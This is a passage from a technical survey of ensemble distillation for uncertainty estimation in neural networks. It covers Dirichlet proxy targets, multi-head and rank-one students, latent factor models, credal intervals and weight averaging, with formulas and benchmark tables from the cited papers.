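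On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, this version of distribution distillation fails. Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021), in *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, found that training did not even begin to converge. They traced the problem to the gradient with respect to the student's logits:

∂L/∂z_c = α_c · [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σₘ ln pₘ(c | x)]

One of their test cases is a student at the start of training, with every α_c equal to 1. The ensemble gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among the others. For 1,000 classes, the sizes of the gradients are:

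| Loss | Correct class | Other 999 classes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (mean distillation) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Dirichlet likelihood | 7.5 | 8,624 |
| Reverse KL to a proxy target, divided by β₀ | 1.6 | 1.0 |

Under the Dirichlet likelihood, each of the 999 unlikely classes has a gradient of about 8.6, slightly larger than the correct class's. The likelihood uses the logarithm of each probability, so the difference between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁸ matters as much as the difference between 0.5 and 0.05. The student therefore mostly learns to match the exact probabilities of irrelevant classes. The same imbalance appears when the student has made a serious mistake, and to a lesser extent near the end of training.

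### A proxy target

The repair has two parts, and the last row of the table shows its effect on the gradients. First, one summarises the members' predictions for each input in a single Dirichlet, the proxy, with parameters β_c = β₀ · p̄(c | x). It has the same average as the ensemble. With K classes, its concentration is:

β₀ = (K − 1) / [2 · (1/M) Σₘ KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ)]

The average KL divergence in the denominator measures how far the members are from their average prediction, so the concentration is low when they disagree strongly. The three members in the earlier photograph example predicted (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1). Their average divergence is 0.067, so β₀ is 14.8 and the proxy's parameters are (7.4, 5.9, 1.5). This Dirichlet has a knowledge uncertainty of 0.062 nats, the same as the ensemble's to three decimals.

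Second, the student minimises the reverse KL divergence, KL(student ‖ proxy). The forward divergence, KL(proxy ‖ student), would have the same problem with unlikely classes as the original loss. Ryabinin and colleagues also add 1 to every parameter of both Dirichlets, which keeps the gradients stable, and divide the loss by β₀. Up to a constant, the result is:

L = E_{π∼Dir(α)}[−Σ_c p̄(c | x) ln π_c] + (1/β₀) · KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

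The first term, the average cross-entropy of predictions drawn from the student's Dirichlet, is close to mean distillation. On its own, it would drive the concentration to infinity. The second term pulls the student towards a flat Dirichlet. This pull is stronger when the members disagree, which makes β₀ small. The student's concentration settles where the two terms balance.

### Results on ImageNet and in translation

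Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten ResNet-50s into one. The last two columns show how well total and knowledge uncertainty separate ImageNet photographs from photographs of new classes.

| | Accuracy | ECE | ECE on corrupted images | AUROC, total | AUROC, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 75.9% | 4.8% | 11.3% | 50.7% | – |
| Mean distillation | 77.0% | 1.6% | 5.8% | 48.8% | – |
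| Distribution distillation | 77.1% | 1.6% | 4.7% | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| Ensemble of ten | 79.0% | 2.3% | 4.5% | 54.6% | 61.2% |

Learning the spread did not reduce accuracy, although both students kept less than 40% of the ensemble's gain. Distribution distillation gave better calibration than mean distillation when the images differed from the training data. On artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, the expected calibration error was 12.1% after distribution distillation and 15.8% after mean distillation.

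The benefit for detecting unfamiliar images is less convincing. The student's knowledge uncertainty was barely better than chance at detecting images of new classes. Ryabinin and colleagues also tried to detect corrupted images, artistic renditions and photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Total uncertainty worked better than knowledge uncertainty in all three cases, even for the ensemble, and the simpler mean-distilled student did slightly better than the distribution-distilled one.

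Translation from English to German gives a much stronger reason to learn the spread. The model chooses among 40,000 word pieces at each step, and the section on language models explains how to extend the method to whole sentences. Translation quality, measured by the BLEU score for overlap with a reference translation, was 28.8 for a single model, 29.4 after mean distillation, 29.5 after distribution distillation and 30.1 for the ensemble of ten. The researchers then gave the models sentences that weren't normal English:

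| AUROC | Student, total | Student, knowledge | Ensemble, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| English with shuffled words | 78.3% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| German | 38.3% | 70.9% | 82.4% |
| French | 15.9% | 60.1% | 73.6% |

The student's total uncertainty was usually lower for French sentences than for English ones, so using it to detect French would have been worse than guessing. Its knowledge uncertainty was higher for the French sentences more often than not. In speech recognition, however, the distribution-distilled student had a word error rate of 7.1%, worse than a single model's 6.1%. Ryabinin and colleagues suspect it needed longer training.

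### When the members don't fit a Dirichlet

The members' predictions may not follow a Dirichlet distribution. Once the average is fixed, only one parameter of a Dirichlet, the concentration, controls the spread. In the photograph example, the members disagree about cat and dog but all give fox a probability of exactly 0.1. The proxy can't represent that agreement and gives the fox probability a standard deviation of 0.08, compared with 0.13 for cat. It also can't represent two separate groups, as when half the members predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and the other half (0.1, 0.8, 0.1).

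On CIFAR-10, Malinin and colleagues found that their student's uncertainty closely matched the ensemble's for familiar images but was consistently too high for unfamiliar ones. Maximum-likelihood training heavily penalises a Dirichlet that gives any member's prediction a very low density, so the student's Dirichlet widens to cover them all. This did not hurt the detection of unfamiliar images, because the student ranked inputs by uncertainty no worse than the ensemble did. However, the student's probabilities were less well calibrated than the ensemble's.

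The ImageNet experiment helps separate the effect of the Dirichlet's shape from the difficulty of training the student. For new classes, the AUROC for knowledge uncertainty was 61.2% with the ensemble's own predictions, 56.2% with the proxy Dirichlet calculated from them, and 53.2% with the student. By this measure, replacing the members' predictions with a Dirichlet accounts for 5 of the 8 percentage points lost.

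The results were different in an earlier version of the paper, where Ryabinin and colleagues measured knowledge uncertainty by the average KL(p̄ ‖ pₘ), the quantity that sets the proxy's concentration. The ensemble scored 62.7%, the proxy 62.9% and the student again 53.2%. The proxy lost nothing on this measure, so the problem was that the student hadn't learned how the concentration behaves on unfamiliar images. A more flexible distribution would not fix that by itself.

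### Distributions over logits and intervals

A student can also predict a distribution over the members' logits. In *A general framework for ensemble distribution distillation*, Lindqvist, Olmin and colleagues (2020) subtracted one class's logit from all the others and had the student output a mean and a variance for each difference. They trained the student by maximum likelihood on the members' logits, as if each difference came from its own normal distribution. The resulting uncertainty has no simple formula, so one runs the network once, draws samples from the predicted normal distributions, applies the softmax to each sample and treats the results as the predictions of ensemble members.

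This gives each class its own spread but leaves out any relation between classes. Relative to fox, the cat logits in the photograph example are 1.95, 1.61 and 1.10, and the dog logits are 0.69, 1.39 and 1.79. The dog logit rises as the cat logit falls, which keeps the probability of fox at 0.1. If the student draws the two logits independently, it may combine the highest cat logit with the highest dog logit, giving fox a probability of 0.07, or the lowest with the lowest, giving 0.17.

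Lindqvist and colleagues tested their student on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption. It was about as well calibrated as the ensemble of ten, but slightly less accurate on clean images than the ensemble or a mean-distilled student. A Dirichlet student behaved similarly, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one distribution over the other. The researchers suggested that working with logits might make temperature annealing unnecessary but left this for further study.

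*Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) trains the student to predict a range for each class's probability instead of a distribution. If each range runs from the members' lowest value to their highest, the ranges in the example are 0.3 to 0.7 for cat, 0.2 to 0.6 for dog and exactly 0.1 for fox, so they do show that the members agree about fox. The paper reports that the student detected unfamiliar inputs as well as or better than several existing methods.

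All these students describe the spread for each input separately, so they don't show whether the member that favours dog in one photograph also favours it in the next. Park and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*, treat each member as a random function and estimate how its outputs for different inputs vary together. They also argue that small students tend to vary less than the ensembles they copy, which makes it harder to preserve uncertainty.

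### Regression

In regression, a student can learn a distribution over the means and noise variances that the ensemble members predict. Unlike the earlier Bayesian student, it can then separate noise in the data from disagreement among the members, even when the noise varies from input to input.

Lindqvist and colleagues demonstrated this on a noisy sine curve. Ten members trained on inputs between −3 and 3, and the student learned from their predictions between −5 and 5, so its transfer set included unfamiliar inputs, as with the spirals. The student reproduced both the noise and the members' disagreement, including outside the members' training range. Its negative log-likelihood was worse than the ensemble's on each of five standard datasets, most clearly for predicting the resistance of yachts (4.30 compared with 3.41).

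The Normal-Wishart distribution, which Ryabinin and colleagues mention as the counterpart of the Dirichlet for regression, links the two kinds of uncertainty directly. When the target is a single number, it assumes that the members' means are normally distributed with a variance equal to the noise variance divided by a parameter κ. It also treats the noise variance itself as random. Averaged over the distribution, this gives:

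variance from disagreement = average noise variance / κ

If two members predict 2 and 4, the variance of their means is 1. κ is then 1 if the noise variance is 1, and 4 if the noise variance is 4. A student that outputs κ along with the other parameters can therefore give the split for every input, even when the noise changes from one input to the next.

### Distilling without a separate ensemble

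All the methods so far require an ensemble. In *Self-Distribution Distillation*, Fathullah and Gales (2022) train the teacher and the student together in one network. They couldn't use ordinary distribution distillation with their DenseNet because the ensemble members were so confident about the CIFAR-100 training images that the distillation became unstable.

In their method, each training image passes once through every layer except the last. The teacher then makes several copies of the resulting features, multiplies each by different random noise and passes it through the last layer. This gives several slightly different predictions, which stand in for those of the ensemble members. The teacher uses these predictions to train on the correct labels in the usual way. The student passes the features through the same last layer without noise and uses the logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet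 distribution. Its loss is the KL divergence from a Dirichlet fitted to the teacher's temperature-softened predictions.

The only extra computation is running the last layer repeatedly during training. The trained model is as fast as an ordinary network, taking 2.3 milliseconds per image compared with 11.5 for an ensemble of five. The table shows results for CIFAR-100. The last three columns give the AUROC for recognising photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar.

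| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 74.6% | 1.11 | 12.0% | 81.8% | – | – |
| Self-distribution distillation | 75.7% | 0.87 | 2.5% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 81.2% |
| Ensemble of five | 79.3% | 0.76 | 1.4% | 87.2% | 86.8% | 85.0% |

The method achieved about a quarter of the ensemble's gain in accuracy and most of its gain in calibration, although Fathullah and Gales note that rescaling can also easily reduce calibration error. Of the model's three scores, knowledge uncertainty was the least useful for recognising house numbers. This isn't very surprising. The teacher's predictions all come from the same features and differ only in the noise, so they can't show what a separate training run would have learned.

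Fathullah and Gales also trained five of these networks and distilled them into one Dirichlet student. Its accuracy rose to 77.7%, and using its knowledge uncertainty to detect house numbers gave an AUROC of 87.6%, better than the five networks together. But this method brings back the extra computation needed to train an ensemble.

### Learning uncertainty from labels alone

Training a Dirichlet network directly on ordinary labels, without any ensemble members, would take even less computation. This is called evidential deep learning, and it has a serious flaw, which is that its knowledge uncertainty doesn't reflect how much data the network has seen. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) explains this with a coin. Suppose 7 of 10 tosses are heads, and the loss is the average cross-entropy of predictions drawn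 from the network's Dirichlet. Spreading the predictions around 0.7 only increases this loss, so the best Dirichlet puts all its probability on exactly 0.7, as it would after 10 million tosses with the same share of heads.

Many evidential methods add a penalty that pulls the Dirichlet towards a flat one. The spread then no longer collapses, but the strength of the penalty determines its size. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, showed that several popular losses are equivalent and derived the Dirichlet that minimises them. If λ is the weight of the penalty and p*(c | x) are the true class probabilities, its parameters are:

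α_c = 1 + p*(c | x)/λ

With three classes and λ = 0.1, the concentration is 13 for every input, however many training examples there are, so the knowledge uncertainty never disappears. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks can detect unfamiliar inputs well even if their uncertainty estimates are poor. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) similarly argues that the learned uncertainty doesn't match a suitable reference distribution.

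This objection does not apply to distribution distillation when the targets come from real ensemble members. The proxy loss from Ryabinin and colleagues has the same form as a common evidential loss, with the ensemble's average prediction in place of the label and 1/β₀ in place of λ. But researchers choose one λ for all inputs, while β₀ depends on how much the members disagree on each input. If more training data makes the members agree, β₀ rises and the student's knowledge uncertainty falls.

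Bengs and colleagues point out that one could fit a Dirichlet by maximum likelihood given a sample of probability vectors, but that no such sample can exist for the true class probabilities, since these are fixed. An ensemble provides a sample of predictions from different training runs, which do vary. The student can learn this variation faithfully, but Wimmer and colleagues' doubts about whether it is a good measure of ignorance still stand.

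Shen and colleagues propose a similar remedy. They train several models on random resamples of the data and distil the spread of the models' predictions into a Dirichlet network. This did better than existing evidential methods in their tests, but the approach requires more computation.

Self-distribution distillation seems to fall in between. Its student learns from a set of varying predictions, but how much they vary depends on noise that the researchers chose, much as the variation in evidential learning depends on λ. More training data would not necessarily make that variation disappear.

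## Students that keep separate members

A Dirichlet student describes how widely the members' predictions spread for an input, but it doesn't keep each member's prediction. An alternative is to train a student with M outputs, each of which copies one member. This requires no assumption about the shape of the spread, and one can average the outputs or measure their disagreement as with the original ensemble. The difficulty is getting M different predictions without running M networks.

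### One body and several heads

Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, split the student into a body and M heads. The body contains most of the layers and processes each input once. Each head is a small network that turns the body's output into its own class probabilities. Head m learns only from member m, and the loss is the average over all the pairs:

L(x) = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ qₘ)

Here qₘ is the prediction of head m. A single output trained on all the members would learn only their average, but separate heads give each member's prediction its own output.

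Matching every member also guarantees a good match to the average. KL divergence is convex, so KL(p̄ ‖ q̄) is never larger than L(x), where q̄ is the average of the heads' predictions. But a student can match the average perfectly without learning any disagreement. If every head outputs p̄, the loss is:

(1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ)

The right-hand side is the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty. In the earlier photograph example it is 0.062 nats, so three identical heads would have a loss of only 0.062 nats. When the members nearly agree on a training image, the loss of identical heads is close to zero, so training does little to make them differ.

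Hydra's heads start out identical. Tran and colleagues first trained the body with a single head on the ensemble's average. They then copied the head so that each member had one, and trained each copy on its own member. When they skipped the first phase, training sometimes failed to converge.

The CIFAR-10 student was distilled from 50 ResNet-20s. Its body was a ResNet-20 without the last residual block, and each head had its own residual block.

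| | Accuracy | NLL | Average knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 92.3% | 0.239 | 0.106 |
| Mean distillation | 89.3% | 0.360 | – |
| Dirichlet student | 87.3% | 0.439 | 0.028 |
| Hydra | 89.9% | 0.318 | 0.007 |

Hydra was 0.6 points more accurate than the mean-distilled student and closed about a third of that student's gap to the ensemble in NLL. The comparison is not quite fair, because the 50 heads gave Hydra 14 times as many parameters. There is also no score for an ordinary ResNet-20, so one can't calculate a retained fraction.

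The heads kept only 7% of the members' disagreement, less than the Dirichlet student did, even though the method is meant to preserve it. This is probably because identical heads incur only a small loss. Tran and colleagues also compared the two students' knowledge uncertainty with the ensemble's on eight test sets, some of which contained shifted or unfamiliar images. Hydra was closer on three and the Dirichlet student on five. Larger heads, with three residual blocks each, seemed to help on shifted CIFAR-10 images.

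Regression gives better evidence for keeping members separate. If two members predict 2 and 4 with little noise, the best single normal distribution peaks at 3, which is very unlikely under both members' predictions. A student with two heads can keep both peaks. Hydra had a better NLL than a student with a single normal distribution on eight of nine standard regression datasets, and the two were practically equal on the ninth.

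### Sharing a weight matrix

Members can share much more than a body. In BatchEnsemble, a design that Wen, Tran and Ba introduced in 2020, all members use the same weight matrix W in each layer, and each member adds only two vectors, rₘ and sₘ:

Wₘ = W ∘ (rₘ sₘᵀ)

The symbol ∘ means multiplying matching entries, so the weight in row a and column b is scaled by the a-th entry of rₘ and the b-th entry of sₘ. The scaling matrix has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of each other. In a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, W has 262,144 weights, and each member adds 1,024 numbers, about 0.4% of that.

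There is no need to build the M matrices, because one can scale the layer's input and output instead:

Wₘ x = rₘ ∘ (W (sₘ ∘ x))

But the scaled input is different for every member, so the computer has to multiply by W once per member. The design therefore saves memory but almost no computation.

Mariet, Jenatton and colleagues distilled ensembles into such rank-one students in 2020, with one subnetwork for each member. Their main claim is the paper's title, *Distilling Ensembles Improves Uncertainty Estimates*. Nam and colleagues ran the same method as a baseline for their perturbed images, and their results can be used to check the claim on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-32s. They rescaled every model's confidence before measuring NLL and ECE.

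| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | Equivalent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rank-one members, correct labels | 93.37% | 0.204 | 0.8% | 1.4 |
| Four rank-one members, distilled | 93.98% | 0.188 | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Ensemble of four | 94.42% | 0.167 | 0.8% | 4 |
| Eight rank-one members, correct labels | 93.47% | 0.202 | 0.6% | 1.5 |
| Eight rank-one members, distilled | 94.15% | 0.182 | 1.0% | 2.4 |
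| Ensemble of eight | 94.78% | 0.157 | 0.5% | 8 |

The last column estimates how many independently trained networks one would have to average to do equally well. Distillation clearly improved accuracy and NLL, but not calibration error after rescaling. The eight-member student needed eight passes per prediction and performed as well as an average of about 2.4 independently trained networks, or 3.0 when it trained on perturbed images.

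Distillation on ordinary images also left the subnetworks nearly identical. They disagreed very little on test images, as did subnetworks trained on the correct labels. Distilling on perturbed images made them disagree more, which supports the idea that the subnetworks become alike because the teachers disagree too little on the transfer set. The student's capacity also matters. When Nam and colleagues distilled four wide ResNets with 146 million parameters into a rank-one student with 1.5 million, accuracy on CIFAR-100 went from 75.17% to 75.19%, and perturbed images raised it only to 76.03%.

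### Members from a random input

A student can generate its members instead of storing them. In functional ensemble distillation, which Penso and colleagues proposed in 2022, the student receives a random vector together with the input, and each vector gives a different member. Using the same vector for several inputs gives predictions from the same member.

The deep latent factor model from Park and Lee does this in a simple way, with the random vector entering only at the end. For regression, a generated member is the function:

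f(x) = μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀ z, where z ~ N(0, I)

For an input x, the student network outputs the mean μ(x) and a vector Φ(x) of q numbers, called loadings. A member's prediction is μ(x) + Φ(x)ᵀz, where the q entries of z are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose q is 1 and the student estimates the prices of two flats, in thousands, with means of 300 and 500 and loadings of 20 and −10. The member with z = 1 predicts 320 and 490, and the member with z = −1 predicts 280 and 510. The student has therefore learned that members with higher predictions for the first flat tend to have lower predictions for the second. In general, the covariance between the predictions for x and x′ is Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′).

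A classifier needs one such function for each of its C logits:

f(x) = μ(x) + L Z Φ(x)

Z is now a random matrix with C rows and q columns, and L is a learned C × C matrix that makes the logits of different classes vary together. The covariance matrix of the logits for a single input is ‖Φ(x)‖² L Lᵀ. Only the factor ‖Φ(x)‖² depends on the input, while L is the same for every input. The student can therefore learn that the members disagree more about one photograph than another, but not that they confuse cat with dog in the first and cat with fox in the second.

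### Fitting the latent factor model

The members are known functions, but nobody knows which z corresponds to which member. Park and Lee treat each member i as a random draw from the model and estimate its zᵢ with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between two steps. They first record every member's predictions on the transfer set and allow for a small error with variance σ². Let fᵢ be the list of member i's predictions, and μ and Φ the student's current means and loadings for the same inputs. The first step estimates:

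E[zᵢ] = (I + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹ Φᵀ(fᵢ − μ)/σ²

If a member predicts 318 and 492 for the two flats and σ² is 100, its estimated z is 0.73. The algorithm also calculates how uncertain this estimate is. In the second step, it adjusts the student's weights by gradient descent to make the members' predictions more likely, averaging over the uncertainty in z. It then estimates z again with the new weights.

EM can get stuck in a poor solution, so Park and Lee start with a simpler phase. They fit the weights and all the zᵢ together, with a penalty if the zᵢ don't look like draws from a standard normal distribution. On a dataset of Boston house prices, this start gave better and more stable results than a random one, unless q was very small.

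Hydra can be seen as a similar model in which each zᵢ is a fixed set of head weights. Park and Lee argue that averaging over z is less prone to bias. Averaging also makes the number of parameters depend on q rather than on the number of ensemble members.

### Results of the latent factor model

For regression, Park and Lee distilled 50 networks into a latent factor student with a single hidden layer. On all six datasets, the student had lower prediction error and better NLL than Hydra. On the Boston data, intervals meant to contain 95% of the true prices contained 96.1% for the ensemble, 92.4% for the student and 90.0% for Hydra.

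The choice of transfer set made a large difference on the same data. One experiment split the training data in half. The student's root mean square error was 3.23 when it learned from the half used to train the ensemble, and 2.88 when it learned from the other half. Mixup increased both errors, although it had helped image classifiers in other studies.

The table shows results for smaller image classifiers distilled from four wide ResNets. The first three columns are for CIFAR-100. In the last column, models trained on CIFAR-10 used knowledge uncertainty to identify house numbers as unlike their training data.

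| | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of four | 81.4% | 0.717 | 1.4% | 94.0% |
| Four small separate students | 79.3% | 1.041 | 12.9% | 90.9% |
| Hydra | 77.4% | 1.291 | 12.7% | 71.8% |
| Dirichlet student | 67.6% | 1.236 | 7.4% | 84.3% |
| Latent factor student | 79.7% | 0.897 | 9.5% | 93.6% |

The latent factor student beat four separate small networks, which need about four times its parameters and computation. It did less well on unfamiliar images that resemble CIFAR-10 more closely, where its AUROC was slightly below the Dirichlet student's (83.6% against 84.3% for CIFAR-100 images, and 82.9% against 84.6% for TinyImageNet).

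Park and Lee describe their method as consistently better than the others on CIFAR, but the Dirichlet student had a lower ECE on both CIFAR datasets. That student's accuracy of 67.6% is suspiciously low, given that Ryabinin and colleagues found no loss of accuracy compared with mean distillation on ImageNet. The comparison also has no mean-distilled student, so we can't tell how much of the latent factor student's accuracy comes from modelling the members. On TinyImageNet, the latent factor student's accuracy was 58.3% and the ensemble's was 68.7%, but most of that loss may come from the student's smaller network.

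Flow matching, another approach in the same comparison, starts with random logits and uses a network to move them gradually towards those of a plausible member. It can represent more complicated distributions, but every sample requires running that network repeatedly. It reached only 64.2% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

### Keeping only the extremes

The credal student from Wang and colleagues, which predicts the range of the members' probabilities for each class, is a compromise between keeping the members and summarising them. For C classes it has 2C + 1 outputs, which are a single prediction p*, the width Δ_c of each class's range, and a number β between 0 and 1 that places the ranges around the prediction:

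p*_c = lowest_c + β Δ_c

β is the same for all classes and makes the prediction sum to 1. In the photograph example, the lowest probabilities are (0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and the widths are (0.4, 0.4, 0). The lowest values sum to 0.6 and the widths to 0.8, so β is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and p* is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). The loss is the cross-entropy for p* plus squared errors for the widths and β.

The total uncertainty is the highest entropy among all the distributions that fit within the ranges, and the data uncertainty is the lowest. Here the highest is 0.949 nats, for (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), and the lowest is 0.802, for (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The difference of 0.147 is the knowledge uncertainty. It is larger than the 0.062 from the usual formula because it depends on the two most extreme distributions instead of an average over the members.

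A single unusual member can therefore have a large effect. Suppose nine members give the first of two classes a probability of 0.9 and the tenth gives it 0.1. The ensemble's average for that class is 0.82, but the probabilities for both classes range from 0.1 to 0.9, so even a perfect credal student would have a p* of (0.5, 0.5), although nine of the ten members agree.

### What ten members cost

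As an example, consider an ensemble of ten ResNet-20s like the one in Tran and colleagues, with 274,442 parameters each. A head has 75,018 parameters, a figure worked out from their 50-head student, and takes about 12% of the computation of a full pass. The rank-one student is assumed to have separate vectors for each member in every layer, which add 1,533 numbers per member, and to share everything else. The latent factor student is assumed to have eight factors, which its last layer computes along with the ten class means.

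| | Parameters | Relative to a plain student | Computation per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain student | 274,442 | 1.00 | 1 pass |
| Latent factor student | 275,017 | 1.00 | about 1 pass |
| Rank-one student | 289,772 | 1.06 | about 10 passes |
| Ten-head student | 949,604 | 3.46 | about 2 passes |
| Ensemble | 2,744,420 | 10.00 | 10 passes |

Heads are the better choice when computation is limited, while rank-one members are better when memory is limited. Reducing each head to only the final layer would shrink the ten-head student to 280,292 parameters and its computation to little more than one pass, but it would leave each head just 650 parameters to represent how its member differs from the others.

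Park and Lee give a formula in which a rank-one network needs only about 5% more computation than one pass. The formula doesn't multiply by the number of members, so it would be right for one member's prediction but not for the average of ten. In their CIFAR-100 experiments, training a rank-one student took 21.5 hours, longer than the 17.4 hours for the four-member ensemble. Hydra took 10.3 hours and the latent factor student 11.3.

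Whether these students still count as single networks depends on whether the goal is to save memory or computation. A rank-one student needs about as much memory as a single network but as much computation as an ensemble. Hydra is almost a plain student if its heads branch off at the last layer and a full ensemble if they branch off at the first, with a continuous range in between. The latent factor student is the only one in the table that produces several members with practically the same memory and computation as a plain student, because generating each member takes only a small matrix multiplication.

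### Averaging the weights

If one only needs a single prediction, it may be possible to skip distillation and average the members' weights:

θ̄ = (1/M) Σₘ θₘ

The result has the size and speed of one member and requires no further training. To see when it might work, write each member's logits as an approximation around the average weights:

f(θₘ, x) ≈ f(θ̄, x) + ∇f(θ̄, x) · (θₘ − θ̄)

The differences θₘ − θ̄ sum to zero, so averaging this over the members leaves f(θ̄, x). So if the members' weights are close together, the averaged network's logits are approximately the average of the members' logits.

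Networks trained from different random seeds usually have weights too far apart to average. For example, one network might have two hidden units, one that responds to whiskers and raises the score for cat by 1, and one that responds to floppy ears and lowers it by 1. A second network might have the same units in the opposite order. The two networks make identical predictions, but after their weights are averaged, each unit responds equally to whiskers and floppy ears, and its effect on the score is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero. The averaged network therefore gives every photograph the same score. Members that start from the same trained network and train separately for a short time are more likely to have compatible weights, but they are also likely to make more similar mistakes, so combining them in an ensemble helps less.

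Distillation can make the weights compatible first. In the 2022 method by Nam, Lee and colleagues, the student is a rank-one network, so only the members' scaling matrices need averaging:

W̄ = W ∘ [(1/M) Σₘ rₘ sₘᵀ]

Averaging the subnetworks works better than averaging independent networks because the subnetworks all share W, so their units correspond. In Park and Lee's experiments, the averaged network reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100, practically the same as the latent factor student. On TinyImageNet it reached only 46.1%, compared with 56.8% for Hydra, although the 2022 paper had reported good results on that dataset with a different architecture. Like a mean-distilled student, the averaged network gives no estimate of knowledge uncertainty.

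## Calibration and behaviour on unfamiliar inputs

A mean-distilled student's output still reflects its total uncertainty, but how reliable this is depends on the input. Suppose a network classifies photographs as cats or dogs. On photographs much like its training images, its confidence should match its accuracy. Photographs of cats and dogs in fog, or of breeds that were not in the training set, still have a correct answer, so one can measure accuracy and calibration, though both usually get worse. A photograph of a bird has no correct answer, so calibration error is meaningless and one can only ask that the network's uncertainty be high. Gawlikowski and colleagues similarly distinguish changed conditions within a task from inputs that belong to a different task. Researchers often discuss all three cases together as "uncertainty", but a student can do well on one and badly on another.

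### Accuracy without calibration

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and distilled each ensemble into a single VGG-16. The table shows their results for CIFAR-100, averaged over three students of each type. The AUROC columns show how well total and knowledge uncertainty separate CIFAR-100 test images from LSUN, a set of photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The last two types of student also trained on the ensemble's predictions for CIFAR-10 images.

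| | Error | ECE | NLL | AUROC, total | AUROC, knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4% | 9.3% | 1.16 | 75.6% | – |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3% | 1.2% | 0.88 | 82.4% | 88.4% |
| Mean distillation | 28.0% | 8.2% | 1.06 | 73.8% | – |
| Distribution distillation | 27.9% | 4.9% | 1.14 | 80.6% | 83.8% |
| Mean distillation, extra images | 28.2% | 1.9% | 0.98 | 80.6% | – |
| Distribution distillation, extra images | 28.0% | 5.6% | 1.14 | 83.6% | 86.5% |

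Without extra images, the mean-distilled student kept 2.4 points of the ensemble's 4.1-point reduction in error, a fraction of 0.59. It kept only 1.1 points of the 8.1-point reduction in ECE, a fraction of 0.14. It was worse than the single network at recognising LSUN images, so the fraction there is negative (−0.26).

The soft labels are probably part of the reason. The ensemble labelled the images it had trained on, where its members agree more than on new images. It also labelled them before augmentation, while the student trained on flipped, shifted and rotated versions. If the ensemble gives a training photograph a confidence of 0.98 but would give a similar new photograph 0.75, the student learns only from the 0.98.

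Differences in training, as well as distillation, may explain why the student did worse than the single network on LSUN. The single network trained for 100 epochs with strong dropout, which switched off half the units at random in each training step. The students trained for 200 epochs and switched off only a tenth. These differences could have affected how confident the networks' predictions were on unfamiliar images.

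Both types of student trained for the same number of epochs with the same dropout, which makes the comparison fairer. Distribution distillation retained 0.54 of the improvement in ECE and 0.74 of the improvement in AUROC by total uncertainty, but its NLL was hardly better than the single network's and worse than the mean-distilled student's. ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class, whereas NLL uses that of the correct class, and the two classes differ for more than a quarter of the test images. The distribution-distilled student's lower ECE therefore doesn't mean its probabilities were better overall.

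*Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020) found a similar ranking with a different kind of teacher, a network that makes several predictions with random dropout. A student trained on the average of these predictions was worse than the teacher on every measure, while one trained on the separate predictions was better than the teacher on most.

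In Park and Lee's experiments with wide ResNets, the Hydra, Dirichlet and latent factor students were also much worse calibrated than the ensemble, so poor calibration isn't specific to VGG-16 either.

Uncertainty can also help find mistakes on familiar images, by showing a person which predictions to check. Malinin and colleagues scored how well uncertainty separates mistakes from correct predictions, from 0% for a random order to 100% if every mistake is more uncertain than every correct prediction. Using the highest class probability, the single network scored 72.5%, the ensemble 75.0%, the mean-distilled student 73.1% and the distribution-distilled student 73.7%. Knowledge uncertainty was worse at finding mistakes on all three datasets, even for the ensemble, probably because many mistakes come from ambiguous images on which the members agree.

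### Extra images in the transfer set

Adding CIFAR-10 images improved the mean-distilled student on CIFAR-100. Its ECE fell from 8.2% to 1.9%, which is 0.91 of the ensemble's gain, and its AUROC for detecting LSUN images by total uncertainty rose by almost 7 points. The CIFAR-10 students, which were given extra images from CIFAR-100, and the TinyImageNet students, which were given extra images from CIFAR-10, showed no comparable improvement.

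| | CIFAR-10 error | ECE | AUROC | TinyImageNet error | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 8.0% | 2.2% | 91.3% | 41.8% | 18.3% | 67.5% |
| Ensemble of 100 | 6.2% | 1.3% | 94.5% | 36.6% | 3.8% | 69.7% |
| Mean distillation | 6.7% | 2.6% | 89.0% | 38.3% | 14.8% | 68.7% |
| Mean, extra images | 6.7% | 2.6% | 88.6% | 38.5% | 14.9% | 68.8% |
| Distribution distillation | 7.3% | 1.0% | 91.5% | 37.6% | 7.2% | 69.6% |
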